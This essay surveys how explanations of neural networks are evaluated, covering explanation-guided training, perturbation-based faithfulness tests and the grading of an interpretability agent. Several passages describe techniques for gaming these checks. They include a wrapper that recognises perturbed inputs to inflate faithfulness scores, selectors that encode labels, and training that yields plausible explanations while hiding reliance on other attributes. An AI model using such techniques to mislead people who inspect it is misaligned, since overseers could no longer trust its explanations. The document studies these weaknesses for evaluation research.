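ActDiff penalises any difference between the network's internal responses to an X-ray and to a copy with the pixels outside the boxes shuffled. It gave the best predictions but a lower overlap than ordinary training. GradMask gave the best overlap, but its predictions were no better than guessing. When the training and test data had the same mix of directions, none of the methods improved on ordinary training, and ActDiff lowered the AUC from 0.76 to 0.60.

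Heatmaps and performance did improve together on simple artificial images, where the shortcut was a box in a bottom corner. Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of poor performance on real X-rays may not be confined to one part of the image. The direction of the X-ray beam, like image sharpness, affects the whole picture, so a network can use it without looking outside the annotated regions. The heatmaps may also have been unfaithful, but the study did not test this. Viviano and colleagues caution that their samples were small and their shifts extreme.

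*Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) found the same disconnect in text classifiers that developers had guided towards the words people marked. In most cases, the guidance did not make the classifiers rely on those words, and higher plausibility did not predict better results on texts from other sources. Forcing the classifiers to rely more on the marked words made results on other sources worse, so relying on the same words as people does not guarantee robustness.

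### Clothes on photographs

With X-rays, it is unclear which evidence a network uses. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) built a dataset in which they controlled the evidence. They measured separately whether guided training changes the network's explanation and whether it changes the network's decision.

They pasted small pictures of ten classes of clothing onto photographs at random sizes, angles and positions, and the network had to name the garment. They made three versions of the data, each with a different shortcut: a coloured square in the upper left corner, a type of background that tended to accompany each garment, or a tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the garment in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images, and in 10% of the main test images, which is chance with ten classes.

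They compared four additions to the usual loss. Two change what the network sees in training:

- "Sufficiency" shows it the garment on a plain background and trains it to give the right label.
- "Uncertainty" covers the garment and trains the network to give all ten classes the same probability.

The other two penalise the explanation. Both first scale the gradient map $\xi$ so that its values add up to 1, and $M$ here marks the garment:

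$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Invariance}} = \sum_i \xi_i\,(1-M_i), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{Alignment}} = 1-\cos(\xi, M)$$

"Invariance" is the share of importance outside the garment, and "alignment" falls as the map becomes more similar to the garment's outline. A fifth version combined all four additions.

Dembinsky and colleagues then tested whether the network did better when the shortcut was random, and whether it relied more on the garment, judging by its accuracy on the garment alone and on the shortcut alone. They also tested whether its explanations were more plausible, meaning that a larger share of importance fell inside the garment, and whether the explanations were more faithful, according to a perturbation test.

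The penalties on the explanation raised the share of importance inside the garment, which they directly optimise, by up to 14 percentage points on average. But they raised accuracy with a random shortcut by at most 1.6 points on average. Training on the garment alone raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points and also shifted the network's reliance towards the garment, but made the explanations only modestly more plausible. The accuracy gains are slightly overstated for every method, because the researchers chose each $\lambda$ by its accuracy on the same test images.

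Training on the garment alone worked best against the square and strongly correlated backgrounds, which disappear when everything but the garment is removed. It helped less against the tint, which also colours the garment. No method helped noticeably when the data had no shortcut.

Dembinsky and colleagues also explained the networks with six methods, although they had used only plain gradients in training. Plausibility rose clearly for the three methods based on gradients and much less consistently for occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which remove parts of the image. If a network had really learned to rely on the garment, one would expect plausibility to rise for all six. The uneven gains suggest that much of the training's effect was to reshape gradients, as in the three-weight network, though the methods that remove parts of the image are also coarser, which may explain some of the difference.

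### More plausible and less faithful

The most instructive case is a convolutional network trained with all four additions on images where the coloured square matched the garment 95% of the time. Training succeeded by three of the four measures. The network was more accurate when the square was random, its accuracy rose on the garment alone and fell on the square alone, and its heatmaps moved to the garment. But the explanation methods scored lower on the fourth measure, faithfulness.

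Before guided training, the network relied on the square and the heatmaps showed this, so the heatmaps were faithful but implausible. Guided training changed the heatmaps more than it changed the basis for the network's decisions. As an invented example, suppose the square accounted for 80% of both the network's evidence and the heatmap before guided training, and for 50% of the evidence but only 10% of the heatmap afterwards. The network would have improved, but its heatmap would now hide most of the remaining problem. A developer who used the heatmap to decide whether the network was ready would be more misled than before.

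Dembinsky and colleagues describe this as an instance of Goodhart's law. Agreement with the annotation is a proxy for a change in the evidence the network uses. Once developers optimise agreement directly, it can improve even if the network still uses the same evidence. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this is a causal failure.

The faithfulness result is less certain than the other three. The faithfulness score depends on how the test alters the image, and it often fell even when training on the garment alone had improved accuracy and reliance. For a second network, a vision transformer, guided training raised the score more often than not.

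The experiment also doesn't show that every explanation penalty is weak. Ross and colleagues penalised the absolute size of the gradients, whereas invariance and alignment penalise their distribution. A network can therefore reduce the share outside the garment by becoming more sensitive to the garment, without becoming less sensitive to the square. The invariance term was also sometimes a hundred times smaller than the prediction loss, although Dembinsky and colleagues report that heavier weights changed the explanations only slightly more. They did not test penalties over a neighbourhood, which produced Ghitu and colleagues' largest gains.

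A developer who uses such a penalty should compare it with training on the object alone, which needs the same annotations and improved accuracy more here.

### The case for the practice

Dembinsky and colleagues think that guiding training with a penalty on the explanation can be useful when the target describes what really produces the label. In their example, *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations*, Talies, Breitbarth and Melching (2025) trained networks to find the tip of a crack. They derived the target explanation from the stress field around the tip, which follows from physics rather than from where an annotator drew a line. On two of their datasets, all five training variants had an average reliability of at least 0.97, but on a third the averages still ranged from 0.67 to 0.94, depending on the variant.

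Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024) offer a different defence in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*. Jacovi and Goldberg objected to pursuing plausibility because it can produce explanations that persuade people without informing them. Resck and colleagues answer that they never train the explanation. They train the classifier on the words people marked, with randomly chosen words from the same text as a contrast, and then explain it with LIME or SHAP as usual. Any gain in plausibility should therefore come from a change in the classifier's reasons.

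This is a sound reason to prefer their design, which resembles training on the garment alone, but the measured gains are small. For a language model detecting hate speech, agreement with the marked words (AUPRC) rose by 1.1 points and accuracy fell by 0.8. For a simpler classifier on the same data, agreement rose by 7.0 points and accuracy fell by 9.4. The researchers chose these versions using results on the test data. They also report that the words LIME ranked highest became better at preserving the prediction on their own. This may be partly because they had trained the classifiers on short fragments of text.

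The most optimistic recent results come from medicine. Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, trained 224 networks to detect seven conditions in chest X-rays, using radiologists' boxes as the annotation. Their penalty keeps the brighter half $\hat{H}^+$ of a Grad-CAM heatmap and measures how much of it lies outside the boxes $M$:

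$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{exp}} = 1-\frac{\sum \hat{H}^+\odot M}{\sum \hat{H}^+}$$

The guided networks' heatmaps were more concentrated and lay more within the boxes. In the example whose training Faruqui and Dubey show in detail, guidance lowered peak accuracy by about 1%. They conclude that guided training improves the "spatial faithfulness" of explanations.

Their scores cannot support that conclusion, because all three measure plausibility. The first, "top saliency precision", is the fraction in the formula above, so it equals 1 minus the penalty. A high value on new X-rays shows that the network has learned to produce heatmaps inside the boxes, even for patients it has not seen. The second score is the share of all importance that falls inside the boxes, which is nearly the same measure. The third counts a box as covered if at least 1% of its pixels belong to the brighter half of the heatmap,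 a condition that a diffuse heatmap easily meets.

The first score is odd even as a measure of successful optimisation, because it fell when Faruqui and Dubey gave more weight to the penalty that is supposed to raise it. The formula may be part of the reason. They define every pixel of $\hat{H}^+$ as either 0 or 1, so a tiny change in the network's weights usually leaves the penalty unchanged. The penalty's gradient is then zero, and gradient descent can't reduce it. Their program presumably used a smoother version.

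To show that the networks' evidence had changed, they would have needed to test the networks' behaviour, but they report no such test. They could have used X-rays from another hospital or swapped side markers like those of DeGrave and colleagues. Similar accuracy is not enough, because Baniecki and colleagues moved heatmaps into and out of radiologists' outlines while accuracy barely changed. The results would be more useful to a hospital that only wanted a program to point to the suspicious region. Overlap with the boxes is the right score for that purpose, as long as nobody presents the output as the reason for the diagnosis.

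### Networks built to explain themselves

Some developers try to avoid the problem by making the explanation part of the computation, as in the selector and predictor that Jacovi and Goldberg discussed for text. The equivalent for graphs is a self-explaining graph network, in which an extractor $e$ passes a small part of the graph to a classifier $g$:

$$f(G) = g\big(e(G)\big)$$

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues showed in *GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (January 2026) that the selected part can have nothing to do with how the network reached its answer, even though the design makes it look like a faithful explanation.

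Their example is a set of graphs made of red and blue nodes, with the label depending on which colour is more common. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, which therefore carry no information about the label. The extractor can count the red and blue nodes, then select the violet node if blue is more common and the green node if not. The classifier only has to learn that violet means one label and green the other. The network is always right, but its explanation is a single irrelevant node, because the extractor has determined the label and encoded it in its choice of node. The encoding is also arbitrary, since swapping green and violet gives an equally accurate network.

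Azzolin and colleagues proved that, for five existing designs, such a network can achieve the best possible value of the training loss. The proof doesn't show that training will find this solution, so they also trained several designs in the usual way, with settings that encouraged small explanations. One network recognised handwritten digits, converted into graphs, with 87% accuracy, but its explanations highlighted the background. Another design reached 95% on the same task and correctly highlighted the digits. On the red and blue graphs, two designs selected green and violet nodes in ordinary training. It is unknown how often this happens with less pressure towards small explanations.

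Someone can also produce such explanations on purpose. Azzolin and colleagues added a term to the loss that pushed the extractor towards nodes they had chosen. This is explanation-guided training with a deliberately useless annotation. They trained one model design to classify the sentiment of sentences while selecting punctuation marks as its explanation, and its accuracy fell only from 84.0% to 82.6%.

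They then used the same technique with explanations that people would consider correct. The networks learned to output these while also relying on attributes that the explanations left out. A developer who wanted to hide a model's use of a protected attribute could do the same, and comparing the explanations with human annotations would make the model look better.

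## Testing explanations by changing the input

Changing the input might expose the hidden attributes in Azzolin and colleagues' last experiment, whereas comparing explanations with annotations would not. If an explanation attributes an output to one word, an evaluator can delete the word and see whether the output changes. This perturbation test needs no annotations because it compares the explanation with the model's behaviour. In Jacovi and Goldberg's film review, an explanation that marked "Iran" would do well on this test, even though the word looks like an odd reason.

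### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The standard scores for text come from ERASER, a benchmark that DeYoung and colleagues introduced in 2019. Comprehensiveness measures how much confidence the model loses when the marked words are gone. Sufficiency measures how well its confidence holds up when only the marked words remain. Write $x$ for the text, $e$ for the marked words, $x \setminus e$ for the rest, and $f$ for the model's confidence in the label it gave the full text:

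$$\text{Comp} = f(x) - f(x \setminus e), \qquad \text{Suff} = f(e) - f(x)$$

*Goodhart’s Law Applies to NLP’s Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) uses this order of subtraction for sufficiency so that higher is better for both scores. DeYoung and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so readers have to check the order before comparing scores across papers.

Take the review "The plot drags, but the acting is superb", with invented numbers for a model that labels it positive:

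| What the model sees | Confidence in "positive" |
|---|---|
| The full review | 0.90 |
| The review without "superb" | 0.35 |
| "superb" alone | 0.85 |
| The review without "acting" | 0.88 |
| "acting" alone | 0.55 |

An explanation that marks "superb" has a comprehensiveness of 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55 and a sufficiency of 0.85 − 0.90 = −0.05. One that marks "acting" scores 0.02 and −0.35, so it is worse on both. An explanation can also do well on one measure and badly on the other. If the review called the acting "superb and wonderful", either word alone might be enough for the model to make the same prediction, and an explanation that marked only one would have good sufficiency and poor comprehensiveness.

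Evaluators usually repeat the calculation for explanations of several lengths and average the results. For images, they often delete patches one step at a time, starting with the most important, plot the model's confidence after each step and report the area under the curve. If the heatmap is faithful, the confidence should fall early, which gives a small area.

### Missing evidence or damaged input

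Removing "superb" leaves "The plot drags, but the acting is". Reviews rarely end mid-sentence like this, and the model has probably never seen one that does, so some of the fall from 0.90 to 0.35 may be due to the broken sentence rather than the loss of "superb".

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) describes an extreme case in which a language model is trained to label single words as positive or negative, and an evaluator removes each word by replacing it with a special mask token. Every altered input is then the same lone mask token, which never appeared in training. The model's output for that input, and therefore every comprehensiveness score, depends largely on the model's random initial weights.

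Hase and colleagues object that scores from replacing words partly reflect a model's random starting weights, whereas people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. The usual objection is that an evaluator cannot tell whether the missing information or the unfamiliar input changed the output. Hase and colleagues think this is slightly wrong, because for one trained model, replacing the word clearly caused the change.

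How the evaluator removes words also affects the result. Hase and colleagues removed the same random words from film-review sentences in different ways. Replacing a word's numerical code with zeros lowered one model's accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than replacing the word with the mask token did.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) reports the same sensitivity in a vision transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into "no lesion", "benign" and "malignant". Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen deleted patches either by painting them black or white, in values outside the scans' normal range, or by attention masking, which stops the transformer from using a patch. The table shows the area under the confidence curve, where lower is better. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM, and Grad-SAM and Gradient Attention Rollout combine gradients with attention weights.

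| Explanation | Black patches | White patches | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, every method scored about the same as a random ranking, presumably because black patches disrupted the network wherever they were. With attention masking, all four methods did clearly better than random. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that rankings depend strongly on how patches are removed. Their results support a milder conclusion, since Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout took the top two places every time and the gaps between them were within the margin of error. The more serious danger is that an evaluator who used only black patches would have concluded that none of the methods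 was informative.

Deleting words can give misleading results even when the shortened text looks normal. In *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2021) imagine two sentences that differ only in the last word, "good" in one and "bad" in the other. An explanation correctly marks the last word in both. Deleting that word leaves the same text, so the model gives both sentences the same label. The label therefore changes for one sentence but not the other, and one of two equally correct explanations appears to fail.

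### A wrapper that recognises damaged text

Hsia and colleagues showed how far a model can exploit the difference between ordinary and damaged inputs. They started with a normal text classifier and an explanation method that marks the top 10% of words.

1. For every training text, they made one copy containing only the marked words and another containing everything else.
2. They trained a second network, the case detector, to recognise whether an input is an ordinary text, the marked words from a text with a particular label, or the remainder of a text with a particular label. With two labels there are five cases.
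3. They wrapped the classifier in a program that consults the detector first. An ordinary text goes to the original classifier. If the input consists of marked words, the program outputs their label with confidence 1. If it is a remainder, the program gives that label confidence 0.

For the review above, a perfect detector would have a comprehensiveness of 0.90 − 0 = 0.90 and a sufficiency of 1 − 0.90 = 0.10. No model can have a higher sum of the two, because that sum is $f(e) - f(x \setminus e)$, which cannot exceed 1.

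On Movies, a collection of film reviews, the wrapper had this effect:

| Explanation method | Comp., original | Comp., wrapped | Suff., original | Suff., wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 | −0.11 | −0.09 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.06 | 0.12 |

The classifier's task score stayed at 92.4. The explanations of ordinary reviews also stayed the same, because those reviews still went to the original classifier. LIME's explanations might be an exception, since LIME queries the model with words missing, which could trigger the detector. Sufficiency rose little because the original classifier's confidence already averaged 85.8% when it saw only the marked words. Its confidence averaged 77.7% when it saw only the remainder, which left much more room to raise comprehensiveness.

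Wrapped random explanations scored 0.65 on comprehensiveness, compared with 0.38 for unwrapped LIME, even though random words have nothing to do with the classifier. The paper gives identical scores for random words on Movies and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, so one of those rows may be a copying error. The conclusion does not depend on those rows, because wrapped random words also outscored unwrapped LIME on the other three datasets, with scores of 0.65 to 0.91 compared with 0.09 to 0.31.

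The scores for random words also show how easy it is to detect missing words. Comprehensiveness could reach 0.65 only if the detector often flagged reviews that were missing a random tenth of their words.

### Explanations that contain the answer

The second test that Hsia and colleagues examined, EVAL-X, is for systems in which a selector passes parts of the input to a predictor. The selector can signal the label through its choice of parts, as in Azzolin and colleagues' graph networks. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) report that a system called L2X selected a single pixel from each picture of a handwritten digit, and its predictor named the digit correctly 96.0% of the time. One pixel contains almost no information about the digit, but the selector can use the pixel's position as a code for the label.

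Jethani and colleagues designed EVAL-X to catch such codes. They train a separate evaluator network $q$ on inputs from which each part is missing with probability one half, choosing its weights to maximise the average of

$$\log q(y \mid x_R)$$

where $y$ is the correct label and $x_R$ is what remains of the input. The choice of parts in training is random, so the evaluator has no chance to learn the selector's code. They then give it only the parts that the selector chose and measure its accuracy. For L2X's single pixels, accuracy fell from 96.0% to 11.4%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

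Hsia and colleagues found two ways for a coded explanation to pass. The first needs only the classifier's label and a list of how often each word occurs in reviews with each label. It highlights the words in a review that are most typical of the label the classifier gave it. In the review above, it would highlight "superb" if the label was positive and "drags" if it was negative. With ten highlighted words per review, the evaluator was right 83.7% of the time, within the 10% drop that Hsia and colleagues allow before they count a code as detected. With 100 words it was right 92.4% of the time, almost the same as the classifier's 92.5%. With five or fewer words, EVAL-X detected the code.

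The second way uses the evaluator itself. Anyone with access to it can search a review for one word that makes the evaluator output the desired label, and highlight that word. Without access, they can train imitations of the evaluator and combine their votes. Such explanations passed the accuracy test once they were 50 words long.

The first result does little damage to EVAL-X, because Jethani and colleagues want to know whether the selected parts are evidence for the label, and "superb" is evidence that a review is positive. The score misleads only if someone takes it as proof that the classifier used the word. As a test of what the classifier used, the word list is another object finder, like GPT-4's rankings in Lu and Ma's study. The second result is a more serious problem, because the search looks for any word that changes the evaluator's prediction, whether or not a reader would count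 it as evidence.

Puli and colleagues (2024), in *Explanations That Reveal All Through the Definition of Encoding*, proved that EVAL-X and two other tests do not reliably rank explanations that don't encode the answer above those that do. They proposed a replacement, STRIPE-X, that ranks them correctly. Using it, they found that a language model's explanations of sentiment labels encoded the answer even when the prompt asked for explanations that did not.

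### Honest evaluators and selection

An evaluator who compares methods on one fixed classifier has no reason to wrap it. Hsia and colleagues changed the classifier while holding the explanations constant, which shows that scores from different classifiers are not comparable. It does not show that the ranking of methods on a single unwrapped classifier is wrong, and the unwrapped scores on Movies look sensible, with LIME at 0.38 and random words at 0.01. Hsia and colleagues object that people can raise these scores without improving the explanations. They do not consider their method cheating, since a benchmark exists to encourage people to raise the score.

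*Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) reports that masking the most important features hurts its new model more than an ordinary transformer, and treats this as evidence that the new model's explanations are more faithful. But the new model may just cope less well with missing features. The paper also measured the effect of masking random features, which allows a fairer comparison. Suppose masking the top features lowers one model's score by 30 points and masking random ones lowers it by 20, while the other model's score falls by 20 and 5. Masking the top features hurts the first model more, but it does only 10 points more damage than random masking, compared with 15 for the second model.

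Picking the best of many explanations can inflate the scores without any change to the model. For SNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, Hase and colleagues tried up to about 1,000 random selections of words for each text and kept the one that left the model most confident. The table shows how many percentage points of confidence the model lost when it saw only the selected words.

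| Way of choosing the words | Ordinary model | Model also trained on masked texts |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 |
| Best of the random selections | −1.5 | 15.4 |

The best random selections made the ordinary model slightly more confident than the full text did, so they appeared better than perfect. For a model that had seen fragments in training, the same procedure lowered confidence by 15.4 points. Much of the apparent success therefore came from the ordinary model's erratic responses to fragments, and a thousand tries were enough to find favourable ones. Selecting for a high score made the score misleading, which is an example of Goodhart's law that involved no wrapper and no intent to deceive.

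Comparing six published methods optimizes against the test much less than making a thousand tries per text does. The optimization still matters when developers tune a new method on the same test they use to announce it. Plain removal remains common. For example, *DMDIntel* (2026) ranks methods for language models by replacing the top words with blanks, and its own method comes first or second throughout. An evaluator can check whether such a lead is real by repeating the test with a different way of removing words, one not used in tuning.

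Sometimes this test cannot distinguish between explanation methods. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) uses three gradient-based methods to explain a network that plans delivery routes. Altering the stop that each method ranked highest changed the network's decision at rates within 0.02 of each other, yet the methods highlighted different kinds of features. A test that alters whole stops may not show which of a stop's features mattered.

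### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed the best-known fix, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), in 2019. The evaluator blanks the pixels that an explanation method ranks highest in every training and test image, trains a new network on the blanked images, and compares its accuracy with that of a network trained on images with random pixels blanked. As in Amara and colleagues' test of graph explanations, the network adapts to missing parts during training.

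As in that test, the new network may also switch to evidence that the original ignored. For example, if a faithful explanation highlights the dog and ROAR removes it, the new network can learn to use the leash and stay accurate, which makes the explanation look wrong. ROAR scores a method on a whole dataset, so users cannot use the score to determine whether a particular explanation is right.

The shape of the blank area can also distort the score. A heatmap that outlines the dog precisely leaves a dog-shaped hole. The new network can learn to recognise the hole, so a better heatmap could get a worse score. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) found that the shapes of the blank areas alone carried almost as much information about the class as the blanked images did.

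Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, checked how often this happens. They took heatmaps from an established method, replaced increasing shares of them with noise, and looked at whether each test ranked the noisier versions lower. In the table, 1 means the removal test ranked the six versions in the correct order, and −1 means it ranked them in exactly the reverse order.

| Images and heatmaps | Plain removal | ROAR | F-Fidelity |
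|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 |

On CIFAR-100 with Grad-CAM, both older tests scored the noisier heatmaps higher. Failures on images occurred only in tests that remove the important parts. When Zheng and colleagues kept the important parts and removed the rest, all the tests ranked the versions correctly. On short film-review texts, even plain removal ranked them correctly. The experiment assumes that the original heatmaps are good and that bad ones resemble noise. An object finder's mistakes look smooth and sensible, and it is unknown how well these tests would detect them.

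### Training on masked inputs

F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues' own test, avoids the leak by training on masks unrelated to any explanation. The evaluator first trains a copy of the network a little further on inputs with random parts missing, up to a share $\beta$ of the input. In the test, the evaluator removes a random selection of the parts that the explanation marks, up to the same share of the input. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and an explanation marks 300 of 1,000 pixels, the test removes at most 100 of the 300, which is no more than the maximum removed in training. The same copy can be used to test every explanation method, whereas ROAR needs a new network for each. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) goes further by making the training and test masks match exactly and keeping them independent of the explanation and the label, so that the masks cannot reveal the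 class.

Both repairs test an altered network. To test the one that people will use, Hase and colleagues show it every text twice during its normal training, once in full and once with 50% to 95% of the words masked at random. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets and nearly eliminated the differences between ways of removing words. Comprehensiveness scores fell by up to 24 points, which suggests that unfamiliar inputs had inflated them.

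Hase and colleagues say that evaluators can be comfortable optimising the scores of a model trained on randomly masked inputs. That may be too confident, because a good explanation keeps only the emotional words of a review and random masks seldom do, so the test inputs are still somewhat unusual for the model. This training also comes too late for a finished model whose developers did not use it. An outside inspector would have to trust the developers' account of the training, and the model they hand over could include a wrapper.

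*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes such training in its definition of faithfulness. The definition requires "agreement", meaning that the importance scores predict the effect of a specified change to the input, and "validity", which for masking means that the model saw masked texts in training. By this standard, the scores in most comparisons of finished models lack validity, whatever ranking they produce.

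### Realistic replacements

An evaluator can also try to make the altered inputs look normal instead of preparing the model for damaged ones. Ge and colleagues replace the marked features with other values and search for a replacement that changes the model's label. This solves their problem with the two sentences, because "good" can become "bad" and vice versa. Their score is the share of inputs whose label changes divided by the average size of the change needed. They checked the score against logistic regression, a model simple enough that an evaluator can see which features it used, and report that the score matched the features' true importance better than existing tests did.

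A replacement word can itself affect the model's output. Changing "the" to "terrible" might turn the prediction for a review from positive to negative, even though the model never relied on "the". Ge and colleagues count on the distance term to penalise such drastic changes, so the result depends on how they measure distance. A program that fills gaps with likely words can cause the opposite error. If it replaces "superb" with "excellent", the output will hardly change, and an explanation that correctly marks "superb" as important will seem wrong.

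Replacements that look natural to people may also work poorly for the model. One method that Hase and colleagues compared filled the gap with likely words from a language model and averaged the predictions of the model being explained. When random words were removed, accuracy was often more than 10 points lower with this method than with the best of the simpler ones. For models without special training, they recommend the mask token or attention masking.

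### Stating the question

These repairs do not determine what a removed word should be compared with. Suppose the model's confidence in the review above is 0.35 with "superb" deleted, 0.60 with "fine" in its place and 0.05 with "terrible". The comprehensiveness of "superb" is then 0.55, 0.30 or 0.85. All three numbers are correct, but each measures the word's effect relative to a different alternative.

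Sarpong and Commey's survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (July 2026) classifies explanation methods by such choices. Every method needs a definition of what it means for a feature to be absent, a reference input to compare with, or some similar assumption. They argue that a result that changes with the reference is not a failure, provided the researcher states the reference and does not present the result as the only right answer. Disagreement between two methods shows something about the model only if both make the same choices. By that rule, there was no reason to expect the gradient and KernelSHAP to agree on Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' tables, because the two methods measured different changes.

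The taxonomy ends with a checklist of ten things to report, including the exact output being explained, what counts as one feature, the reference input, what it means for a feature to be absent, the number of samples and the result of a randomisation test. In one example, the output is an image classifier's raw score for the predicted class, and the reference input is a heavily blurred copy of the photograph. From these details, a reader can tell that the heatmap explains why the photograph's score differs from the blurred copy's score.

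The survey also suggests a test that checks the sizes of the importance scores as well as their order. If $\phi$ lists the scores and $I$ is a random change subtracted from the input, the "infidelity" is

$$\mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I^\top \phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

An explanation can be tested by comparing the change in output that its scores predict with the change that occurs when the input is altered. The result depends on which input changes the evaluator samples, so adding small amounts of noise tests a different claim from deleting features.

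The checklist shows which choices researchers made, but not whether those choices were good. Sarpong and Commey call retraining after removal one of the more defensible tests. Their table of limitations mentions only the computation it requires, and omits that the shape of the blank area can leak information. They ask researchers to report at least one measure of faithfulness, yet they also cite evidence that the method ranked highest by one measure is often ranked lowest by another. A researcher could therefore satisfy that item by computing five measures and reporting only the most favorable score. To prevent this, evaluators can choose the test, the way of removing parts and the random baseline before they see any scores.

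## Grading explanations of a model's internal parts

The explanations discussed so far concern a model's input. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead try to work out what each of the model's internal parts does. They can't look up the right answer for a trained network either, so they also rely on reference answers and proxy scores.

Much of this work concerns transformers, the networks behind language models. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Each layer updates the activations with attention heads and an MLP. An attention head gives each earlier token a weight and copies information from the tokens with the highest weights. An MLP is a small network that transforms each token's activation separately. A circuit is the set of heads, MLPs and connections that carries out one task.

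The best-known circuit performs a task called indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model has to answer "Mary". Some attention heads detect that John's name occurs twice, others suppress attention to it, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the end.

### An agent graded against published analyses

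In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that receives a circuit and works out what each part does. The agent runs on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.1. It can look at where a head attends, translate activations at any layer into the words they favour, and replace a part's output with its output on a different sentence. After each round of experiments, it writes three to five hypotheses and designs the next round. It averaged 14 tool calls per part. Claude then groups the parts that seem to do the same job.

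The reference answers came from six published analyses, each of which sorts a circuit's parts into two to seven groups and describes what each group does. The judge, another language model (GPT-5), matched the agent's description of each part to the published group description that fit best. The agent scored a point if the part belonged to that group.

The agent looked competitive with the experts, although it usually did not match them perfectly. A simpler system, which received a fixed set of experimental results and answered in one pass, did about as well. Unlike the simpler system, the agent tested its ideas on new sentences it wrote, but the score does not reflect this. The short lists of possible answers also help both systems. One circuit has only two groups, so a judge who picked at random would be right about half the time.

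Some disagreements came from problems with the reference answers. The published analysis of the IOI circuit in Pythia-160M, a small research model, labels one head a "previous-token" head, meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues then ran the head on 150 texts from a general collection, and it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them. The label may fit better on the sentences the original researchers studied, but an agent that doubted it would have lost a point for a reasonable observation. The team found similar exceptions in a large group of heads that another analysis describes as fetching the contents of a box.

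Agreement can also mislead when the reference answer is right, because the model may remember the answer from published work. When asked about the IOI circuit without running any experiments, Claude listed its heads by number and gave their roles. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of remembering the circuit. Claude's recall was easy to overlook because during the analysis Claude never said it recognised the task, seldom used the published terms and still made mistakes. For another circuit, Claude did not say it knew the published findings but guessed an algorithm much like the published one.

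### Noise in the evidence

To find out whether the agent relied on its experiments or its memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the experimental results for the IOI circuit. They shuffled each result and mixed the shuffled version with the original:

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled}$$

If the agent were reciting from memory, its score should hardly fall as $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1. Both systems' scores fell substantially once $\alpha$ exceeded 0.7, so memory alone cannot explain their performance.

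Below 0.7 the scores barely changed, which is harder to interpret. Suppose an experiment originally gave "Mary" a probability of 0.9. At $\alpha = 0.7$, at least 0.27 of that remains, while the shuffled copy moves 0.63 to some arbitrary word. If that word differs from one sentence to the next, a careful reader of ten results could still see the pattern. The agent may have seen it this way, or it may have filled the gaps from memory. The fall in scores at high noise doesn't rule out a contribution from memory at low noise, because a model can remember an analysis and still follow strong evidence against it. An unpublished circuit would be a cleaner test.

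### Swapping weights instead of consulting experts

Haklay and colleagues also propose a score that needs no published analysis. If two heads do the same job, then replacing one head's weights with the other's should leave the model's output nearly unchanged. A head has two sets of weights: the KQ weights determine which tokens it attends to, and the OV weights determine what it copies from them. The team swapped each set separately and measured how far the model's probabilities for the next token moved, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero for identical distributions:

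$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2)=\tfrac12\Big(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}(h_1,h_2)}+\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}(h_1,h_2)}\Big)$$

A good grouping puts heads that are close by this measure together, which the silhouette score quantifies. For each head, let $a$ be its average distance to the other heads in its group and $b$ its average distance to those in the nearest other group. The score is the average of $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$ over all heads. It approaches 1 for tight, well-separated groups and is negative when heads are closer to another group than to their own.

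| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | Agent, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
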